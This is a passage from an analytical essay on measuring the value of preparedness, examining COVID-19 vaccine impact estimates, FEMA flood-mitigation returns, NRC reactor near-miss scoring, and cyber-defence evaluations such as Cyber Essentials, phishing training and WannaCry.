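Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, used a similar model for 185 countries. They estimated that without vaccines, 31.4 million people would have died between December 2020 and December 2021, and that vaccination prevented 19.8 million of those deaths. When they fitted the model to officially reported deaths instead of excess deaths, the number prevented fell to 14.4 million.

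Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination*, put the total at 2.5 million by October 2024, of which only about 1.1 million came before the omicron variant appeared in late 2021. (*JAMA Health Forum* published the work in 2025 with the same total, as Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024* reports.) They did not simulate an epidemic. They divided people into groups, mainly by age, and multiplied four numbers for each group *i*:

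$$L=\sum_i N_i\times PI_i\times IFR_i\times VE_i$$

Here *N* is the number of people vaccinated, *PI* is the share of them who would have caught the virus without a vaccine, *IFR* is the share of infected people who die, and *VE* is the vaccine's effectiveness at preventing death. Suppose a million older people get the vaccine. Without it, 20% of them would have caught the virus, and 2% of those infected would have died. If the vaccine prevents 75% of those deaths, it saves 3,000 lives. If 40% would have caught the virus, it saves 6,000.

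| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by late 2021 | 14.4 or 19.8 million | About 1.1 million |
| Infections without vaccines | Simulated, with people mixing as much as they really did | Assumed to be 20% by November 2021 |
| Protection of people who were not vaccinated | Included | Left out |
| Effectiveness against death | Varies with the vaccines each country used | 75% before omicron, 50% after |

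The assumption about mixing is probably the most questionable part of the higher estimate. In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, the virus kills 0.5% of those it infects. The country vaccinates, drops its restrictions and has 5,000 deaths. If it had dropped its restrictions without a vaccine, 70% of people would have caught the virus and 35,000 would have died. If it had kept them, 20% would have caught it and 10,000 would have died. The vaccine therefore saved 30,000 lives compared with dropping restrictions, or 5,000 compared with keeping them, in which case it also let everyone live more normally that year.

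Watson and colleagues' no-vaccine scenario is of the first kind. They kept people's behaviour as it was because they saw no good way to predict what governments would have done instead. They acknowledge that the result depends heavily on this choice, and that the largest effects appeared in countries that vaccinated widely while relaxing their restrictions. The choice is understandable, but governments facing a death rate of one in 200 would surely have acted.

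Other differences between the estimates explain less of the gap than one might expect. In Watson and colleagues' model, protecting other people from infection accounts for only 21% of the deaths averted. Ioannidis and colleagues tested values as high as 40% for infections and 85% for effectiveness, but using both would raise their pre-omicron figure only to about 2.5 million. They suspect that the higher estimate also relies on fatality rates that are too high, especially for old people, and on effectiveness measured before protection waned.

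But their total looks too low. They cite one study estimating that vaccines saved 1.6 million lives in 34 European countries and territories by March 2023, and another estimating 1.18 million in Latin America and the Caribbean by May 2022. Those two regions add up to about 2.8 million, more than the 2.5 million they estimate for the whole world. Other estimates lie in between, including one covering 141 countries that is described in CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*. The true figure for the first year is probably several million, but these estimates don't justify much more precision.

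The dispute matters less for deciding whether the money was well spent. Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026), in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, used Watson and colleagues' estimates and found that each dollar spent returned between $59.70 and $809, depending on how one values health. Scaling all the benefits down to match Ioannidis and colleagues' figure lowers that range to roughly $2 to $43, so the campaign still paid for itself.

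Benjamin and colleagues left out pre-pandemic research spending as "sunk costs". That is reasonable for judging decisions made in 2020, when nobody could get the earlier money back. But this method attributes the whole return to the later spending, so it can't measure the value of the earlier research.

We can instead estimate how many lives the research would have had to save to justify its cost. CIDRAP gives $1.3 million as the worldwide average value that economists put on a life, so the NIH's entire $17.2 billion of vaccine research would need to have saved about 13,000 lives. If a day's delay in vaccination would have led to only 3,600 more deaths, a tenth of the average from Barnsley and colleagues' model, the research would have justified its cost by bringing vaccination forward by less than four days. It very probably brought vaccination forward by at least that much, even allowing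 for the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine.

### Advice, advocacy and training

Philanthropists also funded biosecurity work before COVID-19, much of it at policy institutes. Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million in 2017 and $19.5 million in 2019. It also helped pay for the Global Health Security Index. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* reports that its biosecurity programme has made over 140 grants so far, totalling more than $260 million.

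The programme began five years before COVID-19 and concentrates on threats from advanced technology, such as engineered pathogens, so its grantees' response to COVID-19 only partly tests it. The pandemic is still a fair test for the Center for Health Security, whose experts advised the public throughout the spring of 2020.

Nobody seems to have published a full review comparing what happened in 2020 with what would have happened without these grants. SoGive, which analyses charities for donors, interviewed staff at the Center and three other biosecurity organisations that summer. It asked whether the world would handle future pandemics better, whether biological risks would grow, and how government and donor interest was changing. These questions help a donor decide where to give next, but SoGive did not ask what the organisations' earlier work had achieved.

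The closest thing to a review is an argument within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has close ties to Open Philanthropy. In 2021, critics in the movement cited a lecture posted in late February 2020 in which a physician from the Center said that the virus could not be contained and that masks would be excessive for healthy people. They added that the Center's experts advised against homemade masks in early March, then changed their position by the end of the month. The critics said that many people with far weaker credentials had worked out by the first week of March that masks were sensible.

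Defenders replied that in most places, including London and the United States, wearing a mask before the end of February would have seemed overcautious. One, who disclosed having worked at Open Philanthropy when it first funded the Center, recalled that the Center's director had called for all-out production of protective equipment as early as January. Others warned against comparing the experts' worst moments with the amateurs' best guesses.

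The most useful reply was that the Center could have done badly in February and still have done more good than whoever would otherwise have advised the public. That is the right comparison, but none of the defenders had measured how other institutions did. The World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were also discouraging public mask-wearing, so a journalist who could not reach the Center would probably have heard the same advice elsewhere. The Center's mistake may therefore have changed little, and by the same reasoning the Center deserves little credit for good advice that other experts were already giving.

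People can also give credit to the wrong party. One participant praised the Center for a COVID-19 case database, but another pointed out that a different group at Johns Hopkins had made it. There is a stronger case for crediting the Center's 2018 report, which showed good foresight by listing self-amplifying mRNA vaccines among about 15 promising technologies. But the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines were not self-amplifying, and the report can't have caused the Department of Defense's earlier investments in the field, which began in 2011.

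The effect of training is even harder to trace. Suppose a fellowship trained 100 people in biosecurity and ten of them held senior health posts in January 2020. We would need to know what those ten did differently because of the fellowship, and who would have held the posts without it. Ambitious people apply for fellowships, so some of the ten would have reached the same jobs anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help, if the organisers had kept a list of those applicants.

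### Why some investments can be traced

The mRNA research produced patents, protein structures and trial results, all with dates and owners. Companies needed permission to use some of these, so there were records of who had used them. Evaluators could look at rival vaccines to get some idea of what would have happened without each part of the research. They could also change the date of the first injection in a model.

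Advice leaves much less evidence of its effects. An official may hear the same recommendation from six institutes, act on it, and not remember which institute was persuasive. If any one of the six would have been enough, removing one would not have changed the outcome, even if together they changed the policy. The benefit is also spread over many later decisions, each with other causes.

Work that is harder to trace may still have been as valuable. An institute that persuaded one government to stockpile respirators in 2018 might have saved more lives per dollar than most laboratories did. Funders who reward only what they can trace will spend too much on patentable research and too little on persuading governments. Persuasion is harder to trace partly because of poor records, which institutes could fix cheaply. If an institute had kept its 2018 memo recommending the respirators, and someone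 had asked officials that year why they bought them, an evaluator in 2021 would have had evidence to check.

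## Calculating avoided losses and scoring near misses

Flood protection is easier to evaluate than advice because engineers know a good deal about how water damages buildings. When a flood passes beneath a raised house, they can measure how high the water rose and calculate the damage it would have done had the house still been at its old height. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses this calculation to judge the protection it pays for. Reactor meltdowns are too rare for this method, so engineers estimate how close smaller faults came to causing one.

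### The raised houses of Jefferson Parish

FEMA's *Loss Avoidance Study* (2009), on flood-prone properties in Wisconsin, sets out the method in three phases. Analysts first pick projects with adequate records. They then work out how deep the water would have been inside each building without the project. Finally, they convert depth into money with a depth-damage function, which gives the share of a building's value that a given depth of water usually destroys. They add costs such as ruined contents and temporary housing, subtract the actual damage to get the avoided loss, and divide that by the project's cost. A ratio above 1 means the project has paid for itself.

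In Wisconsin, local governments had bought 92 frequently flooded properties for about $11 million and demolished or moved the buildings. No buildings remained there for later floods to damage, so the entire avoided loss of $14.5 million was the model's estimate.

In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, 23 homeowners had their houses raised after Hurricane Katrina flooded them in 2005. The work cost $2.36 million, most of it public money. After Hurricane Isaac struck in 2012, a FEMA team measured the high-water marks. According to FEMA's *Loss Avoidance Study* of that storm, none of the houses flooded above its new floor, but at their old height they would have had an average of 2.2 feet of water indoors.

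Hurricane Ida followed in 2021. The official high-water marks were not ready in time, so FEMA used a computer reconstruction of the storm surge, which averaged 6.4 feet across the 23 sites. A nearby gauge peaked at 6.9 feet, which suggests the reconstruction was about right. FEMA then priced repairs at 2021 construction costs and added $314 for each day a household would have spent elsewhere. The first two columns below come from FEMA's *Hurricane Ida 2021* (2022). The last column adjusts them for inflation.

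| | Losses avoided | Published ratio | Ratio in constant dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac, 2012 | $2.24m | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ida, 2021 | $3.02m | 1.28 | 1.01 |
| Both | $5.26m | 2.23 | 1.96 |

The correction is needed because FEMA added 2012 dollars to 2021 dollars and divided the total by a cost in 2012 dollars. Construction costs rose 27% between the two storms, according to the index FEMA used. Money saved years later is also worth less than money spent now. If the parish did the work in 2006 and we discount later savings by 3% a year, the ratio falls to about 1.4.

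The result also depends on which houses are counted. FEMA started with 37 raised houses and left out 14 in areas with little or no storm surge. If those 14 cost as much on average as the others and avoided no damage, including them lowers the ratio after Isaac from 0.95 to 0.59. Leaving them out is reasonable when testing whether raised houses stay dry in a flood, but it overstates the return on raising all 37.

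The Ida figure also assumes that if the houses had not been raised, their owners would have repaired them at the same height after Isaac and stayed until the next flood. Some would probably have raised them at their own expense or left. Even so, raising the 23 houses has probably already saved as much as it cost, and FEMA expects this kind of work to last at least 30 years.

### Florida's building code

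The Louisiana calculation relies on a model to estimate the damage to unprotected houses. When protected and unprotected houses go through the same storm, evaluators can compare the actual damage.

Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in 1992 and put 11 insurance companies out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource. It also exposed decades of inadequate building methods in Florida. The state responded with a code for all new homes, which became law in 2001 and was one of the strictest in the country. In *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (2018), Simmons, Czajkowski and Done used ten years of insurance payments to compare houses built before and after the change. They estimated that the code reduced windstorm losses by up to 72%. It saved $6 for every $1 it added to building costs, and paid for itself in about eight years.

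Both groups of houses faced the same storms, so a run of calm weather could not make the code look effective. But houses built under the new code are also younger, and roofs weaken with age, so the comparison is most convincing for houses built just before and just after the change. Researchers also have to allow for differences in size, value and location. Trials have tested aid paid before floods, but a state can't easily assign building rules to houses at random, so this kind of comparison is probably close to the best evidence researchers can get.

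The 72% is probably a better guide to the future than the $6, because the dollar savings depend on how many storms arrive. The insurance data cover 2001 to 2010, including the destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. No hurricane made landfall in Florida from 2006 to 2015, so a study of those years would have had far less damage to compare.

### Why benefit-cost ratios differ

In 2005 the National Institute of Building Sciences told Congress that each dollar FEMA spent on reducing disaster losses yielded about $4 in future benefits. *Benefit-Cost Analysis of FEMA Hazard Mitigation Grants* explains that researchers took a national sample of FEMA's grants and estimated the expected benefits of each. This kind of ratio includes floods that may never happen, while a loss avoidance study counts only floods that have happened.

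The two kinds of ratio can differ widely even if the engineers got everything right. The town council's flood barrier in the earlier example cost £4 million and faced a 10% yearly chance of a £10 million flood, so its expected ratio over ten years was 2.5. If 100 such towns stood on separate rivers, after ten years about 35 would have had no flood, giving a ratio of zero, 39 would have had one, giving a ratio of 2.5, and 26 would have had two or more, giving a ratio of at least 5. The average would still be 2.5, but it would rise to 3.8 if evaluators studied only the towns that flooded.

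FEMA selects projects in much this way, because it does loss avoidance studies on projects that a hazard has "tested" (the term in its training material). Averaging the published ratios would therefore exaggerate what the whole programme has saved so far. A low ratio may also mean only that a project is new. In Birmingham, Alabama, an early round of buyouts cost $36 million and had avoided more than $60 million of losses by 2000. A later round cost $7 million and had avoided only $3.4 million by then, but it was less than two years old.

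Ratios calculated in advance depend heavily on assumptions. *Natural hazard mitigation saves* (2017), an update of the 2005 work, assumed that buildings last 75 years instead of 50 and counted avoided cases of post-traumatic stress disorder. Both changes are defensible, but they raise the ratio even though no project became more effective. If the yearly benefit is constant, the longer lifetime adds 15% to the total at a 3% annual discount rate, but only 3% at a 7% rate. Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 3% has a far larger effect, raising the value of 50 years of benefits by 86%.

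The Florida ratio changed between versions. An earlier summary, *Economic effectiveness of implementing a statewide building code*, gives the same 72% reduction in losses but a return of $5 per dollar and a payback period of about ten years. Benefits are well above costs at a ratio of either 5 or 6, so the change hardly affects the verdict, but it would matter for a project with a ratio near 1. FEMA also has an interest in high figures. Its *Hazard Mitigation Assistance Loss Avoidance Study Summaries* introduces the studies by stating that demonstrating cost-effectiveness "is crucial for continued support".

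### How a reactor fault gets a score

No commercial reactor in the United States has suffered core damage since Three Mile Island in 1979, so there are no recent American meltdowns to compare. But smaller faults are common, and in 1978 a review group recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) make more use of them to assess risk. After Three Mile Island, the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do so, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

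The programme uses event trees, which start with an initiating event, such as a loss of outside power, and branch at each safety system according to whether the system works. Every path ends with the reactor either safe or damaged. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, each conditional on what happened earlier on the path.

To score a real event, an analyst uses the NRC's model of the plant and sets the probability of the initiating event to 1. Equipment that failed during the event also gets a failure probability of 1, while equipment that worked keeps its usual failure probability because it could have failed. The analyst then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage. The total is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have damaged the core.

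When an inspector finds broken equipment but no initiating event has occurred, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. If a broken generator adds 2 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of core damage and nobody notices for three months, the increase is 5 in a million.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives three thresholds, which apply to both kinds of score:

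| Probability of core damage, or increase in it | NRC's term |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor |

For initiating events the lowest threshold is somewhat higher at some plants, which keeps routine shutdowns off the list.

### Crediting the last barrier

Suppose a chemical plant has three barriers to prevent an explosion if its cooling fails. One day the cooling and the first two barriers fail, but the operators open a relief vent in time.

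| Barrier | Usual chance of failure | What happened | Chance used in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown | 2% | Failed | 100% |
| Backup pump | 5% | Failed | 100% |
| Operators open the vent | 10% | Worked | 10% |
| All three fail | 0.01% | – | 10% |

The bottom row is the product of the figures above it, assuming that the barriers fail independently. The near miss scores 10%, a thousand times the risk that a cooling failure normally carries.

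If an explosion would have done £100 million of harm, and nothing else could have stopped it, the vent prevented £100 million of harm that day. A manager deciding whether to keep the vent has to allow for the times it will fail. When the first two barriers fail, the vent reduces the chance of an explosion from 100% to 10%, which is worth £90 million. But they rarely fail together. Averaged over all cooling failures, the vent lowers the chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which is worth £90,000 per cooling failure.

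These figures are also based on the assumption that nobody could have stopped the explosion without the vent. If the staff had a 30% chance of doing so by improvising, the vent's expected contribution that day falls to £70 million.

### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020 a windstorm cut all six outside power lines to Duane Arnold, a nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down, and two diesel generators kept the safety systems running until an outside line came back about 23 hours later. Debris clogged a strainer in the cooling water supply for one generator, but operators bypassed it and the generator kept working.

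Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, estimated the chance of core damage at 8 in 10,000, although the plant came through safely and inspectors found no significant violations. About a third of that probability came from one scenario, in which both generators and both high-pressure cooling systems fail and nobody restores power within half an hour.

In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for extreme events, which they did partly by adding portable pumps and generators known as FLEX equipment. With FLEX left out of the model, the chance of core damage from this storm rises to 78 in 10,000. By this estimate, FLEX removed about 90% of the risk.

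However, the staff at Duane Arnold never used the FLEX equipment. They considered moving it into position after the storm but left it where it was, and the plant would have come through that day just as well without it. FLEX reduced the risk of a meltdown, but it can't be credited with preventing one in Iowa. The reduction in risk is the more useful figure for a regulator deciding whether to require the equipment, because the plant's own generators might fail next time.

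### Errors in the model

Hunter's 90% uncertainty range for the storm runs from 1 in 10,000 to 20 in 10,000. The treatment of FLEX is especially uncertain. Early data suggested that portable generators were three to ten times as likely to fail to start as permanent ones, and Hunter assumed that FLEX equipment was three times as likely to fail. Assuming ten times instead raises the score to 12 in 10,000. The model's figures for human error in using FLEX were placeholders, and making those errors five times as likely raises it to 19 in 10,000. None of the tests Hunter reports would take the storm below the threshold for an important precursor, so that classification is more reliable than the exact score.

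Such scores are hard to check against experience. The scores on the NRC's list of significant precursors from 1974 to 2002, the year of the latest entry, add up to about 1.0. If the scores are right, we would expect about one core-damage accident from faults this serious. There was one, at Three Mile Island, which the NRC left off the list because the core was damaged. This is mildly reassuring, but a single accident is compatible with a true expected number anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6. Most of the total also comes from just two events, a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama (0.4) and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California (0.3).

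When barriers can fail from a shared cause, multiplying their failure probabilities as if they were independent can make a disaster look far too unlikely. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 1975, resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of all three emergency feedwater pumps. If each pump had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a million. At Duane Arnold, the storm sent debris towards the strainers for both generators. As NRC (2021) pointed out, the generators also power the pumps that supply their cooling water, so a failure of either system can disable the other.

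The NRC's models allow for shared causes, but analysts have to identify them and estimate how often they occur. In the chemical plant, suppose that 1 cooling failure in 100 comes from a flood, and that each barrier then has a 50% chance of failing. All three barriers would fail in about 1 cooling failure in 740, rather than 1 in 10,000. If we know only that the first two have failed, a flood is the most likely cause, and the chance that the vent fails too is 39%. An analyst who overlooked floods would score the near miss at 10% and overestimate the protection the vent provided.

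### Missing reports and false comfort

The programme's analysts can score only the faults they learn about. Hunter (2025) writes in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* that plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts examined 24 closely and found nine precursors. They learned of a tenth, a generator failure at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, from an inspection finding, because the plant had not filed an event report. Operators often don't have to report the failure of one part of a system if a duplicate is still available.

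The law requires nuclear plants to report many faults. Where reporting is voluntary, a rise in near misses may only mean that staff are more willing to report them, much as Sweden had a long list of Y2K faults because it reported them thoroughly. Even complete counts can mislead, because near misses vary so much in severity. Two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so a regulator could halve the number of precursors and barely change the risk.

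People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers tend to count an event as a success if chance prevented a failure, and so feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, they gave participants data about failures, and gave some an extra paragraph about near misses to see how it affected their decisions. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risk if they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and less if they see it as one that almost happened.

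A score can help correct this mistake. If each near miss had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chemical plant would have a 59% chance of surviving five in a row. Its managers might then trust the vent completely, although the next near miss would be as dangerous as the first.

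## Cyber readiness: certificates, outbreaks and war

Cyber attacks are far more common than serious reactor faults, so there are more cases for comparing organisations that prepared with ones that did not. The comparison is still hard because many victims keep attacks secret or never notice them, and because attackers react to defences. Unlike a hurricane, a criminal who can't get into one company can try another.

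### Where the 92% comes from

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common attacks from the internet. To earn a certificate, which lasts a year, an organisation must show that it has five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can use which accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates.

According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page, organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Clark, then cyber security minister, cited this figure in her October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* and said the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security.

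IASME, the company that runs the scheme, had published the figure a month earlier in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024), without explaining how it was calculated. Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, written for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. An older figure of 80%, from claims made in 2022, is explained more clearly. It comes from comparing certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy, according to the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned from a consultancy. The 92% may come from the same comparison, but none of these sources gives the number of policies or claims behind it.

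The figure means something only if it compares rates. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations hold a certificate, as The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* points out, so they would make far fewer claims in total even if the certificate did nothing. Clark's wording, that certified organisations are 92% "less likely" to claim, does imply a rate. Several things besides the controls could lower that rate:

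- Careful organisations are more likely to get certified, and they would probably have had fewer incidents anyway. This is confounding again.
- An organisation that pays for cyber insurance may do so because it expects trouble. One that gets a free policy with its certificate may forget that it has one.
- The free policy has narrow terms. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* limits it to organisations with a turnover under £20 million and caps the total payment at £25,000. If the comparison group includes bigger companies with wider cover, more of their incidents will lead to claims.

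These influences multiply. Suppose certified organisations would have had 60% fewer incidents even without the controls, and that they claim for incidents half as often. The controls then need to prevent only 60% of the remaining incidents to produce the published figure of 92%, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 is 0.08. That would still be an excellent result for five basic precautions. If the controls had no effect, the other influences would have to make a more than twelvefold difference to explain the 92%, which seems unlikely.

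There is also technical evidence that the controls work. DSIT cites a 2015 assessment by Such and colleagues, who examined 200 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over the internet. They judged that the controls would deal with 99% of them, and that an organisation without controls would be exposed to all 200. But few organisations have no controls. In a 2023 survey, 20% of British businesses, and 61% of large ones, reported following all five, although most had no certificate. The 99% figure therefore overstates what a typical organisation gains by getting certified.

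### An evaluation built on opinions

The 2024 evaluation surveyed 606 users, meaning organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse, and 516 organisations that had never had one. The evaluators also interviewed 33 of the users and wrote three case studies. They mostly asked people what they thought. Of the users, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 85% believed the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. The evaluators did not try to measure whether certified organisations suffered fewer successful attacks, because attacks may be infrequent and victims may not disclose them.

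These answers are weak evidence of the scheme's effect. Organisations that had never been certified reported similarly high understanding and confidence. The evaluators thought these organisations were probably overconfident, but users could be too. Users were also more worried about an attack, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10 compared with 3.7. The evaluators plausibly attributed this to greater awareness, but organisations already facing more danger may also have been more likely to get certified.

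When asked how fully they would have adopted each control if they had never been certified, the users gave average scores between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. If they are right, the certificate may have added little, even if the controls are very effective. But DSIT warns that people may overestimate what they would have done unprompted, and one large company said certification had drawn its attention to 500 or 600 machines near the end of their life.

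The two groups were also hard to compare. IASME and the certification bodies sent most of the invitations to users, so nobody knows the response rate. For the other group, interviewers phoned 8,845 organisations and got 491 responses. The evaluators adjusted for size and nation but did not match organisations on anything else.

Counting incidents would not have solved the problem. In an earlier survey that DSIT cites, 50% of certified organisations said someone had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24% of uncertified ones. Certification may help people notice attacks, so a simple count could make it look harmful. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which interviews the same organisations repeatedly, also found that those that had suffered an incident with real consequences were more likely to have improved their use of the five controls by the next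 interview. In a single survey, organisations with good controls might therefore report more past damage because the damage had led them to adopt the controls.

Following organisations over time doesn't remove every difficulty. About a third of those that reported a harmful incident at one interview reported only harmless ones at the next. They may have become more resilient, but an ordinary year often follows an unusually bad one regardless of what an organisation does.

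Government contracts could provide a fairer test. About 35% of users said they first got certified mainly because a contract required it, so these firms were not simply the most careful ones. An evaluator could compare firms that won such contracts with firms that narrowly lost, scanning both groups for unpatched systems before and after the award. The scans would measure weaknesses rather than losses, but the results would not depend on anyone's opinion or on which firms report incidents.

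### A randomised trial of phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into opening harmful links or giving away passwords, and many employers send fake ones to train their staff. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised trial of this training at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Over eight months they sent ten fake phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. They randomly assigned people to get either no training or one of several kinds of training after falling for an email.

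On average, the trained groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. People who completed an interactive version of the training were 19% less likely to fail later, but they had chosen to finish it, while most people spent very little time on the training pages. Those who finished may have been more conscientious and less likely to click anyway. Without the random assignment, an evaluator might have reported the 19% reduction as the effect of training.

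Even a real reduction in clicks may not prevent a break-in. If 10% of 19,500 people click on a malicious link, there are 1,950 clicks. Reducing the rate to 8.3% leaves about 1,620, and an attacker may need only one. The trial tested only these training methods at one employer, and trained staff may have warned untrained colleagues, which would make the measured effect too small. Still, the trial is much stronger evidence than a survey asking whether employees felt better prepared.

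### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry began locking computers and demanding payment to release them. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Because the same program attacked many organisations on the same day, evaluators can compare them more fairly than they could using years of scattered incidents.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that the attack affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS). The attack also affected 603 other NHS organisations, almost all of them GP practices. NHS England estimated that it led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

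Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March, and the NHS's technology agency sent alerts about it on 17 March and 28 April. Every infected NHS organisation had computers that were unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support. Most infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. Properly managed firewalls would also have kept WannaCry out, even where machines were unpatched.

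Because engineers know how WannaCry spread, we can be fairly confident that patching would have prevented the infections. We are less sure how much of the total disruption a single trust could have avoided. The last two columns of this table combine the National Audit Office's findings with inferences from them.

| Trusts | Number | What happened | Would patching its own computers have helped the trust? |
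|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 34 | WannaCry locked their devices | Yes, very probably |
| Disrupted but not listed as infected | 46 | Many shut systems down as a precaution, and some relied on an infected trust's systems | Only partly |
| Showed signs of contact with WannaCry | 21 | Nobody was locked out | Unknown |
| No reported effect | 135 | Patched, protected by firewalls, or not reached in time | Unknown |

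Many of the 46 trusts might have stayed online if they had received clear advice that morning. The Department of Health had a plan for responding to a cyber attack but had never tested it locally, so staff did not know who was in charge and reported the attack to various bodies, including the police. Rehearsing the plan might have helped these trusts more than patching their software.

The attack stopped that evening partly by accident. A security researcher registered a web address that WannaCry tried to contact, and found out afterwards that this prevented the program from locking more devices. Some of the 21 trusts that showed signs of contact may have been infected after that, and so escaped without any preparation of their own. (In others, security staff may have contacted the address while investigating.)

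Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east. NHS England thought this was because the attack reached those areas earlier in the day, not because their security was worse. A trust in the south that was not infected may just have been lucky with the timing. To measure how much patching helped, an evaluator would need to compare patched and unpatched trusts among those that WannaCry reached before the researcher stopped it. The Department could not have identified the patched trusts, because it had no formal way of checking whether trusts followed the alerts. On the day of the attack, officials set one up and asked trusts to report by midnight.

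The earlier inspections also couldn't be used to judge whether preparation had helped. The NHS's technology agency had assessed security at 88 trusts, and none had passed. At least 54 of the 88 were not infected, so failing was a poor guide to which trusts would be. A graded score would have been more useful, because it could have shown whether trusts with better security fared better.

### The London bombings

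Terrorist attacks had already tested preparation for computer failures. Before studying the Year 2000 problem, Anderson had worked as a consultant helping companies plan how to recover from disasters. The computer industry sponsored papers claiming that the average firm could not survive for long without its computers and that only 20–40% of firms had properly tested recovery plans. The papers concluded that a disaster would put the average firm out of business. Their sponsors stood to gain from this conclusion, because a company that wanted a backup site had to buy a second mainframe.

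In 1993 an Irish Republican Army bomb in Bishopsgate, in London's financial district, destroyed the computer systems of hundreds of firms. Some banks lost access to their data for days because their main and backup sites were both inside the area the police closed. Yet Anderson found no report of a firm going out of business. After a later bomb in London's Docklands also destroyed computer installations, companies bought new equipment and were running again within days.

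The papers made a testable prediction, and it was wrong. Suppose the Bishopsgate bomb hit 300 firms and 60% had no tested plan. If each of those 180 firms had even a 5% chance of closing, we would expect nine closures, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 10,000. Some small firms may have closed unreported, but the claim that the average firm would fail is very hard to defend.

The bombings don't show that recovery plans are useless, because Anderson looked at whether firms survived, not how much money they lost, and did not compare firms with plans to firms without them. Firms in the 1990s could also fall back on paper more easily than most can now. The next time a disaster hits hundreds of firms at once, someone could record which ones had tested their plans and how many days each took to reopen.

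### Ukraine's defences and Russia's attacks

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many experts expected its cyber attacks to do serious damage. Russia had carried out around 800 attacks by the end of March, but they seemed to cause only limited disruption. Beecroft (2022), in *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, asks how much foreign support helped limit the disruption.

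Before the invasion, foreign governments and companies spent years training Ukrainian specialists and helping reform the country's laws. As tensions rose, American military teams also went there to hunt for network intruders. These efforts left some serious gaps. For example, much of the government's data was still on servers inside Ukraine, where it was vulnerable. After the invasion, companies including Microsoft, Google and Amazon helped move data abroad, and security firms provided free protection and shared intelligence about attacks. Beecroft concludes that long-term training was valuable but no substitute for rapid reinforcement. It is hard to divide the credit between the two, because training may have helped Ukrainian staff make better use of the emergency help.

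Ukrainian officials called the foreign help vital. But Beecroft relied largely on interviews with ten people from organisations that took part in the defence, and he warns that they discussed only what they were willing to make public. Other analysts thought Russia had prepared badly, or wanted to keep Ukrainian networks running so it could spy on them.

In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, also for Carnegie, Bateman (2022) thinks the main reasons Russia's cyber operations achieved little militarily were probably its limited capacity, weaknesses in its wider military and political institutions, and an exceptional defence by Ukraine and its partners. Russia could apparently keep up an intense campaign for only a few weeks, and it continued to attack targets in other countries. Bateman adds that the operations might still have been of little military use even if several of these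 factors had been reversed. The defence might therefore have made little difference to the war while still sparing Ukrainian civilians and businesses a great deal of harm.

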